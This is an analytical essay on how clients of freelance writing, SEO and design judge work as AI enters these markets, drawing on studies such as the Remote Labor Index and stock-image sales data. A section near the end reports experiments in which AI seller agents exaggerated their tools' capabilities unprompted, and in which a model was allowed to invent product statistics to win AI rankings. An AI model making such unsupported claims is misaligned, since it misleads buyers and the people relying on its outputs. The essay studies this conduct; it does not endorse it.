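Clients probably avoid giving bad ratings because they don't want to hurt a freelancer they have just worked with. They may also fear an argument. As high ratings become normal, each lower rating does more damage, so clients become even less willing to give one. The platform accidentally tested this when, after ten months, it began publishing averages of the private scores in batches. The private scores immediately started to rise, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Because the batches mostly hid who had given which score, kindness explains the rise better than fear of retaliation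 does.

Inflated ratings still carry some information. *Reputation Inflation* implies that about 81% of contracts ended with a rating above 4.75 stars, and that about 5% of those clients said privately that they would not hire the freelancer again, compared with about 57% of clients who gave lower ratings. A rating even slightly below the top is therefore a serious warning. A top rating makes a bad hire less likely, but the shop can't use it to learn which of two well-rated writers checks facts.

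Even an honest rating would come too early. Clients answered the private question when the contract ended, so an owner who had just received a fluent article with the wrong sharpening angle would sincerely have answered "definitely yes".

### Cheaper, worse or just as good?

Demand for freelance writing fell soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites a study of a leading platform by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, which found that job posts for writing and coding that AI could easily do fell by 21% within eight months, relative to work that depends more on manual skills. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelancers in writing-related work on Upwork lost 2% of their monthly jobs and 5.2% of their monthly earnings. The results may differ so much because the first study measured clients' job posts and included coding,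 while the second tracked individual freelancers. Since the Upwork freelancers' earnings fell more than their number of jobs, their pay per job must also have fallen, by about 3%.

Three explanations fit these numbers. Clients might have mistaken worse writing for good writing, they might have knowingly accepted worse writing because it was cheaper, or the AI's writing might have been just as good for their purpose. A count of job posts doesn't show which is right, or even that anyone bought AI writing from a freelancer, since many clients presumably used ChatGPT themselves. Both studies also cover the first months after ChatGPT's release, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

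A copywriter whom Simon Willison quoted in April 2023 described a clear case of the second explanation. The copywriter had just lost a main client, a marketer who said that AI's work wasn't nearly as good but that "he can't ignore the profit margin". The account is anonymous and unconfirmed, but the decision it describes is plausible.

Suppose a product description by a human writer costs $200 and brings in $500 of profit before that cost, while an AI version costs $5. The AI version is the better purchase if it brings in more than $305, so it can be almost 40% less effective. A buyer who chooses it knowingly is serving the business's real interests, even though the writing is worse. If the human version would bring in $2,000, the AI version can be only about 10% less effective. Few buyers can make this comparison reliably, because they know the prices exactly but not how much profit each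 version would bring in.

The copywriter's client was also a marketer. If he was passing the copy on to his own customers, he kept the saving while they got the weaker text, and his margin depended on whether they noticed. The choice would then have served his interests but perhaps not theirs.

Clients can also use AI to bargain without buying any AI work. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. One, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, asked clients why they offered less, and they said they could do the work with AI too. The price can fall this way even if the client hasn't tried the AI or is wrong about what it can do. Another freelancer, who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said that basic tasks AI now does in two minutes used to pay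 well. He blamed falling prices first on inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then on design templates and AI.

Hasan calls the result an adoption bind. Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the time saved leads to lower prices. The interviews illustrate how this could happen but can't show how common it is, since only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly and their accounts of what clients think are second-hand. If the bind is widespread, it could affect quality as well as pay, because by Klein and Leffler's argument a writer who earns almost nothing on each article has little to lose by skipping fact-checking.

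### Readers and experts disagree

The third explanation, that AI writing may be as good, has some experimental support. Hasan cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and graders who read the texts scored their quality 18% higher. The experiment tested people working with AI, not AI alone.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with skilled human writers. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models from 2024 were given the same instructions and examples, and wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing where they came from.

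The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The reported odds imply that they chose the AI passage for writing quality in about 27% of pairs, while the general readers did so in about 57%. For 30 of the authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the models (trained it further) on that author's complete works. After that, the trained writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

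| Who judged the writing quality | AI given instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% chose AI | 58% chose AI |
| General readers | about 57% chose AI | 70% chose AI |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion experiment with the same kind of task, recorded the reasons people gave. Lay judges mostly praised passages for flow, organisation and clarity, and often for being easier to follow. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives. In fiction, lay judges may partly be rewarding the surface and experts the substance. But a shop's customers are lay readers too, and an article they find easy to follow has a real advantage over one they don't.

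The experts' verdict also changed after the model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning removed some of the clichés that had given AI passages away, and a leading AI detector that had flagged 97% of the earlier passages flagged only 3% of the new ones. So developers could fix at least some of what the experts had disliked. The models in the experiment are now about two years old.

These comparisons still differ from commercial writing. The judges compared literary passages whose content the instructions had fixed in advance, so they didn't have to notice factual errors, such as a false statement about knives. The general readers also barely agreed with one another. When judging quality in the first round, they scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained writers scored 0.41. One shop owner's opinion of a draft may therefore be a poor guide to what the shop's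 customers will think.

People who know the subject may also edit AI drafts less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts and considered them closer to ready for submission. The amount of editing doesn't show whether the AI abstracts needed less work or only looked as if they did.

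### What clients don't know about AI use

Most people can't tell when a text comes from an AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews studies in which people judged short self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day do much better. A client who rarely uses AI would therefore probably struggle to spot AI writing, and the freelancer may not realise this.

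Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Almost two thirds of the freelancers thought clients could recognise AI use from the work most of the time. Clients rated their own confidence that they could do so at 3.1 out of 5. The most common policy among the interviewed freelancers was to mention AI only if the client asked, and some took a client's silence as permission. In the surveys, 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would.

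About 81% of these clients encouraged AI for at least some tasks, and only 14% discouraged it entirely. Many would presumably have accepted the same deal if they had known a freelancer used AI, so not disclosing it is often harmless. The exceptions are when the client might have offered less for an article that took ten minutes, as the clients in Hasan's interviews did, or might have checked the facts more carefully. Most freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that fear of the client's reaction wasn't why they kept quiet, and that mentioning AI felt as unnecessary as naming their email software. Still, a freelancer who expects a client to ask for a discount has a financial reason to say nothing.

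A ban may not help the clients who object to AI. When Hwang and colleagues showed clients' written policies to another 100 freelancers, many saw a ban as a reason to stay silent about any AI they used, since disclosing it would prove they had broken the rule. Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it.

### The result for the client

These studies measured replies, offers, completed jobs, star ratings, willingness to rehire, edits and readers' preferences, but not whether the writing later achieved its purpose. Even the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects, grades only the files they deliver. Articles written to rank in search are a partial exception because anyone can look up their ranking, but a high ranking doesn't necessarily lead to sales.

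One reason for the gap is that a small buyer could hardly measure the writing's effect on sales even if it wanted to. Suppose that 2% of visitors to a product page buy a knife, and that a cheaper description would lower this to 1.8%, a loss of one sale in ten. To detect the difference reliably, the shop would have to show each version to roughly 75,000 visitors. With 1,000 visitors a month, the test would take more than twelve years. A retailer with 50,000 visitors a week could finish it in three weeks and would then know whether the better writer was worth the money.

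## What does the market for search engine optimisation reward?

If the knife shop pays a specialist to move its sharpening guide up in Google's results, the owner can check the guide's position a few weeks later. That position is a harder test than a two-minute inspection because it doesn't depend on whether the owner liked the article. But it is still only a proxy for sales, one of several between the delivered article and a purchase.

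| Step | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article delivered | The client, by reading it | The same day |
| Page indexed (Google has stored it and can show it) | The site's owner, in Google's free Search Console tool | Days to weeks |
| Rank for a search phrase | Anyone who runs the search, though usually the specialist reports it | Weeks to months |
| Visits from search | The site's owner, in Search Console | Month by month once the page ranks |
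| Sales | Only the shop, if it traces sales to pages | Months, and longer for a small shop |

A high rank for a popular phrase now tends to bring fewer visits than it used to, because Google often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the other results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites evidence that these summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. A search specialist could therefore keep a shop at the rank it paid for while visits to its site fell.

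Specialists can also choose whether to report appearances in search results, clicks or sales. In November 2024, SE Ranking, a company that sells SEO software, published 2,000 unedited AI articles on 20 new websites. According to *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, written by the company's marketing chief for Search Engine Land, the articles appeared in search results almost 1.1 million times over 16 months and received 1,381 clicks. If one visitor in a hundred had bought something, the 20 sites would have made about 14 sales in total. An agency with these results could truthfully have told its client only about the million appearances.

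### A penalty after three months

Checking visits and sales may still not protect a client if the harm comes later. Suppose the knife shop gets 5,000 visits a month from search, and one visitor in a hundred buys a knife at a profit of $30, so it earns an average of 30 cents per visit. A specialist charges $1,500 for 500 AI-written pages, one for each combination of knife, steel and sharpening stone. The pages bring 2,000 extra visits in the first month, 4,000 in the second and 6,000 in the third, and the new visitors buy as often as the old ones.

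By the end of month three, the 12,000 extra visits have earned the shop $3,600, leaving it $2,100 ahead after the fee. Then Google penalises the whole site. The new pages lose all their visits, and the rest of the site loses 4,000 of its 5,000 monthly visits, which costs the shop $1,200 a month. The gain is gone before the end of month five. If the penalty lasts all year, the shop is $8,700 behind at month twelve.

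| After month three | Gain at month 3 | Gain at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, and the new pages keep 6,000 visits a month | $2,100 | $18,300 |
| Penalty for the rest of the year | $2,100 | −$8,700 |
| The shop deletes the pages and recovers after three months | $2,100 | −$1,500 |
| Penalty on a site that had no other visits to lose | $2,100 | $2,100 |

Both of Fiverr's rating deadlines would have passed before the penalty, while visits and sales were still rising, so even an owner who checked those figures carefully would probably have given five stars. A contract that paid per visit would also have rewarded the specialist for these pages if it had ended by month three.

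The specialist hasn't necessarily cheated the client. With these figures, the pages are worth buying on average if the chance of the year-long penalty is below about 68%. An owner who knew the risk might reasonably take it, but one who didn't know has taken it without realising.

The last row shows why penalties don't deter everyone. Someone who builds a site only to collect search traffic can keep the early profit and start another site. The shop has an existing business to lose, so the same penalty hurts it far more.

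In two reported cases, sites that published pages in bulk drew search traffic and then lost most or all of it. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how the marketer Jake Ward copied the list of pages on a rival's spreadsheet tutorial site and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. Causal's traffic then fell from about 610,000 visits in early October 2023 to 190,000 by mid-December. We can't tell whether Causal lost overall without knowing its traffic before the articles and what the visits were worth. Lakhani, writing in the affiliate-marketing trade press, describes a practitioner who put thousands of templated pages on three sites. Each site got around 200 clicks from likely buyers within a couple of months, and then a Google spam update cut them to zero.

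### How AI-written pages rank

Before AI-written pages were common, search engines already had trouble with pages written mainly to rank well. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues followed the results for 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised and to earn more from affiliate links, and they showed signs of lower text quality.

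Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of pages on the crawlable web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on the best-linked sites. Since links help a page to rank, searchers may rarely see much of this text.

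The marketing agency Graphite found a higher share. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite found that about half of new online articles were written mainly by AI, and that this share had been stable for more than a year. The two findings are compatible because Graphite counts new articles, while Visokay and colleagues count everything in the archive, including pages from before ChatGPT.

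*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and co-authors, 2026) examined the top 20 results that Bing returned during 2025 for each of 10,000 wikiHow article titles. It tested 15 pages for AI writing from each of the 18,169 sites that had enough text. AI had written most of the text on 13.6% of these sites. Their median position in the results was 12, compared with 11 for the other sites, so Bing hardly seemed to penalise them.

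The test wrongly labelled only 0.12% of human-written sites as AI-written. It missed most text from the newest models, so the true share of AI-written sites is probably higher. But the comparison of positions covers only sites that had already reached the top 20, and getting there may have been harder for AI-written sites. The comparison is also weak evidence about Google, which ranks pages in its own way.

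SE Ranking's experiment tracked AI-generated pages on Google for 16 months. Google indexed about 71% of them within 36 days, and in the first month about 28% ranked in the top 100 for at least one search phrase. After about three months, only 3% did. More than half of the clicks came in the first two and a half months.

The fall doesn't show that Google marked the articles down for being AI-written, because the sites were new, nobody linked to them, and the experiment had no human-written articles for comparison. SE Ranking's *How AI-generated content performs in search* describes six AI-assisted articles on the company's established blog. Together they received more than 2,300 clicks in about a year, more than the 2,000 articles on the new sites. People helped to write the six, so their editing could explain the difference, but the blog's reputation probably mattered a lot too. SE Ranking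 benefits from the conclusion that AI writing can't replace SEO.

The same experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a specialist caused a rise in traffic. In August 2025, around the time of a Google spam update, ten of the 20 sites suddenly appeared in search results much more often for two weeks, although nobody had changed them. A specialist who had started work on one of them that month could have claimed credit, and the owner would have had no easy way to check.

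### How Google changed the rules

SEO clients want visitors from Google, so Google can change which SEO work is profitable. In April 2022, Google's John Mueller said that text from machine learning tools broke the company's guidelines because it was automatically generated. This rule became impractical once anyone could produce fluent text with AI and lightly edit it. In February 2023, Google said that appropriate use of AI was acceptable, and in March 2024 it announced a policy against what it calls scaled content abuse.

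Google prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". Five hundred near-identical pages can therefore break the rule even if freelancers wrote them, and using AI to write a useful article doesn't break it. Google doesn't say how many pages it takes for the policy to apply.

Google enforces the policy through automated systems, which lower a site's position without notice, and human reviewers, who notify the owner and allow an appeal. Rijo explains that offending pages can also lose the right to show Google's ads. Since December 2024, Google Ads has rejected ads linking to sites that a reviewer has removed from search. A shop could therefore lose its free search traffic and be unable to buy replacement traffic from Google.

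Google now updates its spam detection more often. The update of 24 June was the second of 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*). Another followed 55 days later, on 18 August. The next came 37 days after that, on 24 September (Schwartz, 2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*). According to reports described in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026), the August update mainly caught mass-produced AI text.

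Faster enforcement makes mass-produced pages less profitable, even for people with no other traffic to lose. In the worked case, the buyer would have lost $900 if the penalty had come after one month and gained only $300 if it had come after two. Cheaper AI makes the pages more profitable. If the 500 pages had cost $100 to produce, their owner would have been $500 ahead after one month. So Google has to catch the pages sooner as they get cheaper to make, though no spam update catches every offender.

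There is no good public estimate of how many offenders Google catches. In *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, Gabe (2026) describes sites that lost much of their traffic and says recovery is possible but usually takes months. Gabe is a consultant who sells help with recovery, and the cases come from sites that Gabe noticed or whose owners asked for help. Owners whose sites broke the policy but kept their traffic had little reason to ask.

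For legitimate businesses, the policy brings the seller's incentives closer to the client's interests, at least when clients know about the risk. It does much less about hidden faults in ordinary work. The knife shop's one article with the wrong sharpening angle isn't scaled content, so the policy wouldn't stop it from ranking.

### Getting into AI answers

Some search engine optimisation now targets the answers that chatbots and AI search tools write instead of search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing a page so that these tools cite or recommend it more. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed GEO in a 2024 paper. They gave a model a question and a fixed set of five pages, changed one page, and measured how many words of the answer drew on it. They reported that adding statistics, quotations and citations made pages considerably more visible in AI answers.

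Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *C-SEO Bench* on more than 1,900 questions about products, news, debates and other subjects. Most of the methods did little, but the order in which the search system gave the pages to the model mattered far more, so ordinary SEO was still the better investment. The gains also shrank as more pages used the same method, because only one page can be cited first. An agency therefore can't use the same method to move all of its competing clients up.

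Later methods adjust the text to the AI system's choices, and some of them do better. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports consistent gains on three datasets from a method that infers which features an AI system prefers and rewrites pages to match. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tried five methods on real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six pages for each brand's product, one in plain language and five rewritten. The pages listed the same specifications and almost the same price. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the six pages and rank them.

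A method called CORE repeatedly revises a text according to how an AI ranks it, using ChatGPT's own rankings in the last phase. CORE's versions came first for 66 to 76% of brands, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The results varied widely between tests. In a run with equal prices, Gemini put CORE's version first for 82.5% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. Claude, which received the text directly, ranked CORE's versions last on average and most often preferred the plain original.

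The test also skipped a hard part of the job, which is getting the AI to find a shop's page among thousands of others. The researchers told each system which pages to open. Because results vary with the system and the order of the links, a seller of optimisation services can run several tests and show the client the best one. For now, a page's position in an AI answer is a less reliable measure of success than its position in Google's results.

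Citations can mislead clients too. Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google's AI summaries had become much less likely to cite such lists. Of the AI answers that did cite one, 83% left out the company that had published it. In those cases, a client paying for citations would have got them, but the answers would have recommended its competitors.

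Constant optimisation could also make AI rankings worse at identifying good pages. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds in which an AI ranked pages and the lower-ranked ones were partly rewritten to resemble the winners. In all six subject areas, resembling the winners became a weaker sign of quality, as judged by a separate AI. For general web questions, the correlation fell from about 0.20 to 0.10. When pages in three of the areas moved towards random targets instead, the correlation barely fell or rose slightly in two of them, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the decline. The pages mostly didn't get worse. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, and the correlation was weak to begin with.

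### When the client gains and the searcher loses

Work that serves the client can still harm the people who read it. Both groups matter, but only the client pays the specialist.

| | Searchers get good information | Searchers are misled |
|---|---|---|
| **Client gains** | An accurate guide ranks well and sells knives | Invented figures win a product recommendations |
| **Client loses** | An AI Overview repeats an accurate guide, and few people visit the shop | Mass-produced pages get the whole site removed from search |

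One method that Kong and colleagues tested instructs a model to add persuasive statistics and allows it to make them up. All 80 of its product descriptions contained numbers that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". ChatGPT ranked these versions third of six on average, compared with fifth for the originals. A shop could thus gain from false claims, but it could gain more from CORE, which did best and had an unsupported number in only one of its 80 descriptions. That check covered only numbers in the descriptions, however, and all five methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which would be dishonest in a real shop.

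Misled readers can hurt the client later by returning products or not coming back, but this matters less to a site that doesn't expect them back. He and Govindan found newsletter and similar audience-building tools on 2.3% of AI-dominated sites and 7.1% of others. The AI-dominated sites seem to earn more of their money from single visits, so they lose little when a reader is disappointed. Google has more reason to keep these readers satisfied because it wants them to keep searching. Its spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search, which an earlier version didn't mention.

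AI agents may mislead third parties even when nobody asks them to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets in which AI agents sold real software tools to other AI agents. Ten of the tools fetch data from Amazon and ten from Instagram. The researchers first ran every tool to find out which of 360 questions it could answer. Each tool then got a seller agent, which saw a sample of the tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The seller's only goal was to get its tool chosen more often in the next round. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions.

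All five AI models tested as sellers began to claim more than their tools could deliver. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and did buyers little harm. In 11 of the 16 markets with these models, buyers chose correctly slightly more often at the end than at the start, probably because the longer lists of features helped them identify good tools.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half the claims had no support in the sample output the agent had seen. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all sounded alike. On Amazon, the share of questions for which buyers chose a tool that could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. The best tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 11%, while tools that could answer almost nothing went from attracting no buyers to winning a quarter or more of the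 choices.

The owners of those weak tools benefited, but buyers and the owner of the best tool lost out. The ten owners couldn't gain as a group, because buyers made the same number of choices in every round. However, each market used a single model for all ten sellers, so the experiment doesn't show whether one exaggerating agent would beat nine restrained ones, which an owner choosing a model would want to know. The buyers also had no ratings and no memory of earlier purchases, so a bad reputation couldn't hurt a seller.

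Nobody had trained these agents specifically to win customers. Other experiments suggest that such training makes models more deceptive. When Tang and colleagues added one sentence asking the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the exaggeration became mild. But the tool's owner writes the seller's instructions, and an owner whose tool provides no answers has little reason to add that sentence.

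## What do buyers of design and advertising reward?

If the knife shop orders a logo, the owner sees nearly all of it in a few seconds. If the shop buys a photograph to put above an article, it is mostly paying for how the picture looks. The owner's approval at delivery is therefore a better guide to the shop's real interests than it was for the article that gave the wrong sharpening angle several paragraphs down.

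Some of a logo's value is still hidden from the buyer. A designer can deliver the logo as a vector file, which stays sharp at any size, or as an image made of pixels. The two look the same on a screen, but the pixel image will blur when a signmaker enlarges it for the shopfront. The owner also can't tell by looking whether the logo resembles another company's trademark, or whether customers will remember it.

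### Judging AI work against a professional's

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark to measure how often a client would accept an AI's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture and audio. Clients had already paid for most of them. Each project consists of a brief, the files a freelancer needs and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

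An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must finish the job without asking questions. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's as a "reasonable client" would. They give it 1 if such a client would reject it, 2 if it meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and 3 if it is also better overall. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard.

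The evaluators forgave small flaws if the professional's version had similar ones. Their training covered common faults in AI work, such as unreadable lettering or a pixel image where the client needs a vector file. They had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average, far longer than the shop owner's two-minute look.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all the work that the evaluators had passed. Two of the researchers also judged a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

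In October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, out of $143,991 for the whole set.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete or malformed | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent from one file to another | 14.8% |

Many deliverables had more than one of these faults. One agent produced an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. Most clients would notice such faults within two minutes, so these early failures are weak evidence about hidden ones.

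The agents did best at audio editing, sound effects, report writing, interactive charts, and logos and advertisements. Manus successfully made two Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe pictures. When Scale AI launched the index, it observed that agents were good at creating something new from a simple request and bad at precise editing. One agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. It ignored the client's picture and submitted two new rings, which didn't match each other.

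The automation rate covers logos along with much harder work such as architecture, so it doesn't measure how often AI succeeds at logos alone. It probably understates how much freelance work AI can do, since Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing on the grounds that AI could already do many of those jobs.

### The rise to about 16%

By July 2026, the best automation rate had risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

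Some reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% means 35 successes out of 218. The current figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 probably completed three of the remaining 22 projects.

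In late July, Fable 5 was also first on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, at 15.80%, with no later model listed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested newer models on tasks from their own research organisation, including graphic design, and judged the results by the standards they set for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. That figure is the share of a scoring guide that the models' work met, and it isn't comparable with the RLI's automation rate because a logo could meet two thirds of the requirements and still be useless to the client.

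The rise on the index reflects changes in the setup as well as better models. In the first round, an AI deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to generate. In July, each project could take up to 24 hours and cost up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agents could use more than 30 professional programs. The July setup also added a second AI agent, which examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Such a critic can catch a missing file or a picture that doesn't match the brief. But it looks for the same things as the evaluators, so it improves the work mainly in ways that an inspection can detect.

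### What a closer look finds

As AI work improves, its remaining faults are becoming harder to see. One brief in the index asks for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture might well have approved the work, then run into trouble when somebody tried to use the model.

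Fable 5's attempt at the ring was much better than earlier ones, but a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety said none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it chose to show would pass as finished work.

The Center also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge to pass about 3% of earlier models' work, as the humans had, and then used it on two newer models.

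| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that the human evaluators accepted 15 of 240 projects and the judge accepted 43, so the judge must have accepted at least 28 that the evaluators rejected. The Center says this is because AI agents are still poor at operating professional software. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry.

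Like the AI judge, a hurried client doesn't open the 3D file. If such clients make similar mistakes, they would have accepted almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as careful clients would. The comparison is loose, because people and AI judges overlook different things, and the Center had few successes from earlier models to calibrate the judge on. Still, the judge's error appeared only with the newer models, which fits the idea that their work improved faster in appearance than in underlying quality.

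Careful inspection can also cost too much. Suppose a client tries an AI before hiring a freelancer for $200, and the AI has a 15.8% chance of doing the job properly. The attempt saves the client $31.60 on average. Twenty minutes of checking at $60 an hour costs $20, which leaves less than $12 to pay for the AI. Such a client may reasonably not use AI at all, or may use it without checking the work. If the chance of success were 70%, the attempt would save $140 on average, easily enough to justify the inspection.

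The index therefore measures acceptance by an unusually careful client, who has been told what to look for and has a professional's version for comparison. It is stricter than the market in one respect, because a real client can ask for changes. Some of the rejected work might have needed only one more round of revision. The index also doesn't measure business results. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search engine optimisation and other work that takes time to evaluate, and nobody ran the Halloween advertisements to test whether they led to sales.

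### What buyers of stock images chose

Stock-image sites license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, who see each picture before choosing it. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large site that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-made pictures and began doing so about six months later. Sellers had to label these pictures, and the site suspended the accounts of sellers it caught lying about them. All pictures cost the same, so buyers, unlike clients of freelance writers, couldn't save money by choosing AI.

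The site still banned AI pictures involving real brands, so Goldberg and Lam could compare 1,445 search terms for which it allowed AI pictures, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names. They attributed to AI only the change in the first group that exceeded the change in the second.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gave revised estimates for the same site.

| Change after the site admitted AI pictures | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
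|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | +136% |
| New pictures made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The introduction to the 2025 paper gives smaller increases, 78% for pictures and 39% for sales, because it reports coefficients on a logarithmic scale. The table above converts these to ordinary percentages. For example, a coefficient of 0.786 means the number of pictures rose by a factor of e^0.786, or about 2.19.

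The growth in total sales is less certain than the fall in sales for artists who didn't use AI. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed it sold in its first month. When they spread the sales over the months in which pictures typically sell, the 2025 estimate of growth in total sales dropped from 48% to about 13%. The fall for pictures made without AI hardly changed, at about 34%.

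The comparison group isn't ideal either. Before the change, buyers bought 82% of new brand pictures but only 24% of the others, so the two markets were already quite different. Artists who stopped making pictures of tennis balls may also have switched to brands. Goldberg and Lam found similar trends in the two groups before the announcement, and their results largely held when they matched the groups in other ways.

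In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga artwork. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who didn't rely on AI uploaded significantly less. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next. This fits the inconsistencies that evaluators found in the Remote Labor Index. A client who needs only one picture can pick the generator's best attempt, but that doesn't work for a set of twenty that have to match.

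### Did those buyers benefit?

Many buyers of stock images chose AI images even though they could see the label and the picture and the AI images were no cheaper. This is stronger evidence that AI served them than a five-star rating for an unread article. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg calling the findings good news for consumers, who got more variety and bought more.

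Buyers of pictures on less common subjects may have gained most. In the 2025 estimates, total sales rose by about 63% for search terms with relatively few pictures and by 35% for the rest. AI apparently supplied pictures that had been too expensive to make for a small number of buyers.

According to Goldberg and Lam, the buyers also prefer pictures that nobody has used before because these help their pages rank in search results. An AI picture could therefore serve the buyer's goal even if it looked no better than an old photograph.

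But sales are a rough measure of benefit. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a fixed number of pictures, so an extra picture within that limit costs them nothing, and some of the new sales could come from subscribers using up their allowance. Buyers also had more pictures to look through, and the share of new pictures that sold fell by about five percentage points.

The study's finding that quality improved doesn't settle the matter, because its measure of quality was also based on sales. Goldberg and Lam trained a program on pictures from before the AI policy to predict which ones would sell. Given one picture that had sold and one that hadn't, the program picked the right one about 72% of the time. Higher scores therefore meant that the new pictures looked more like those buyers used to choose. A blogger buying a picture would also care whether readers stayed on the page, and the study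 had no data on that.

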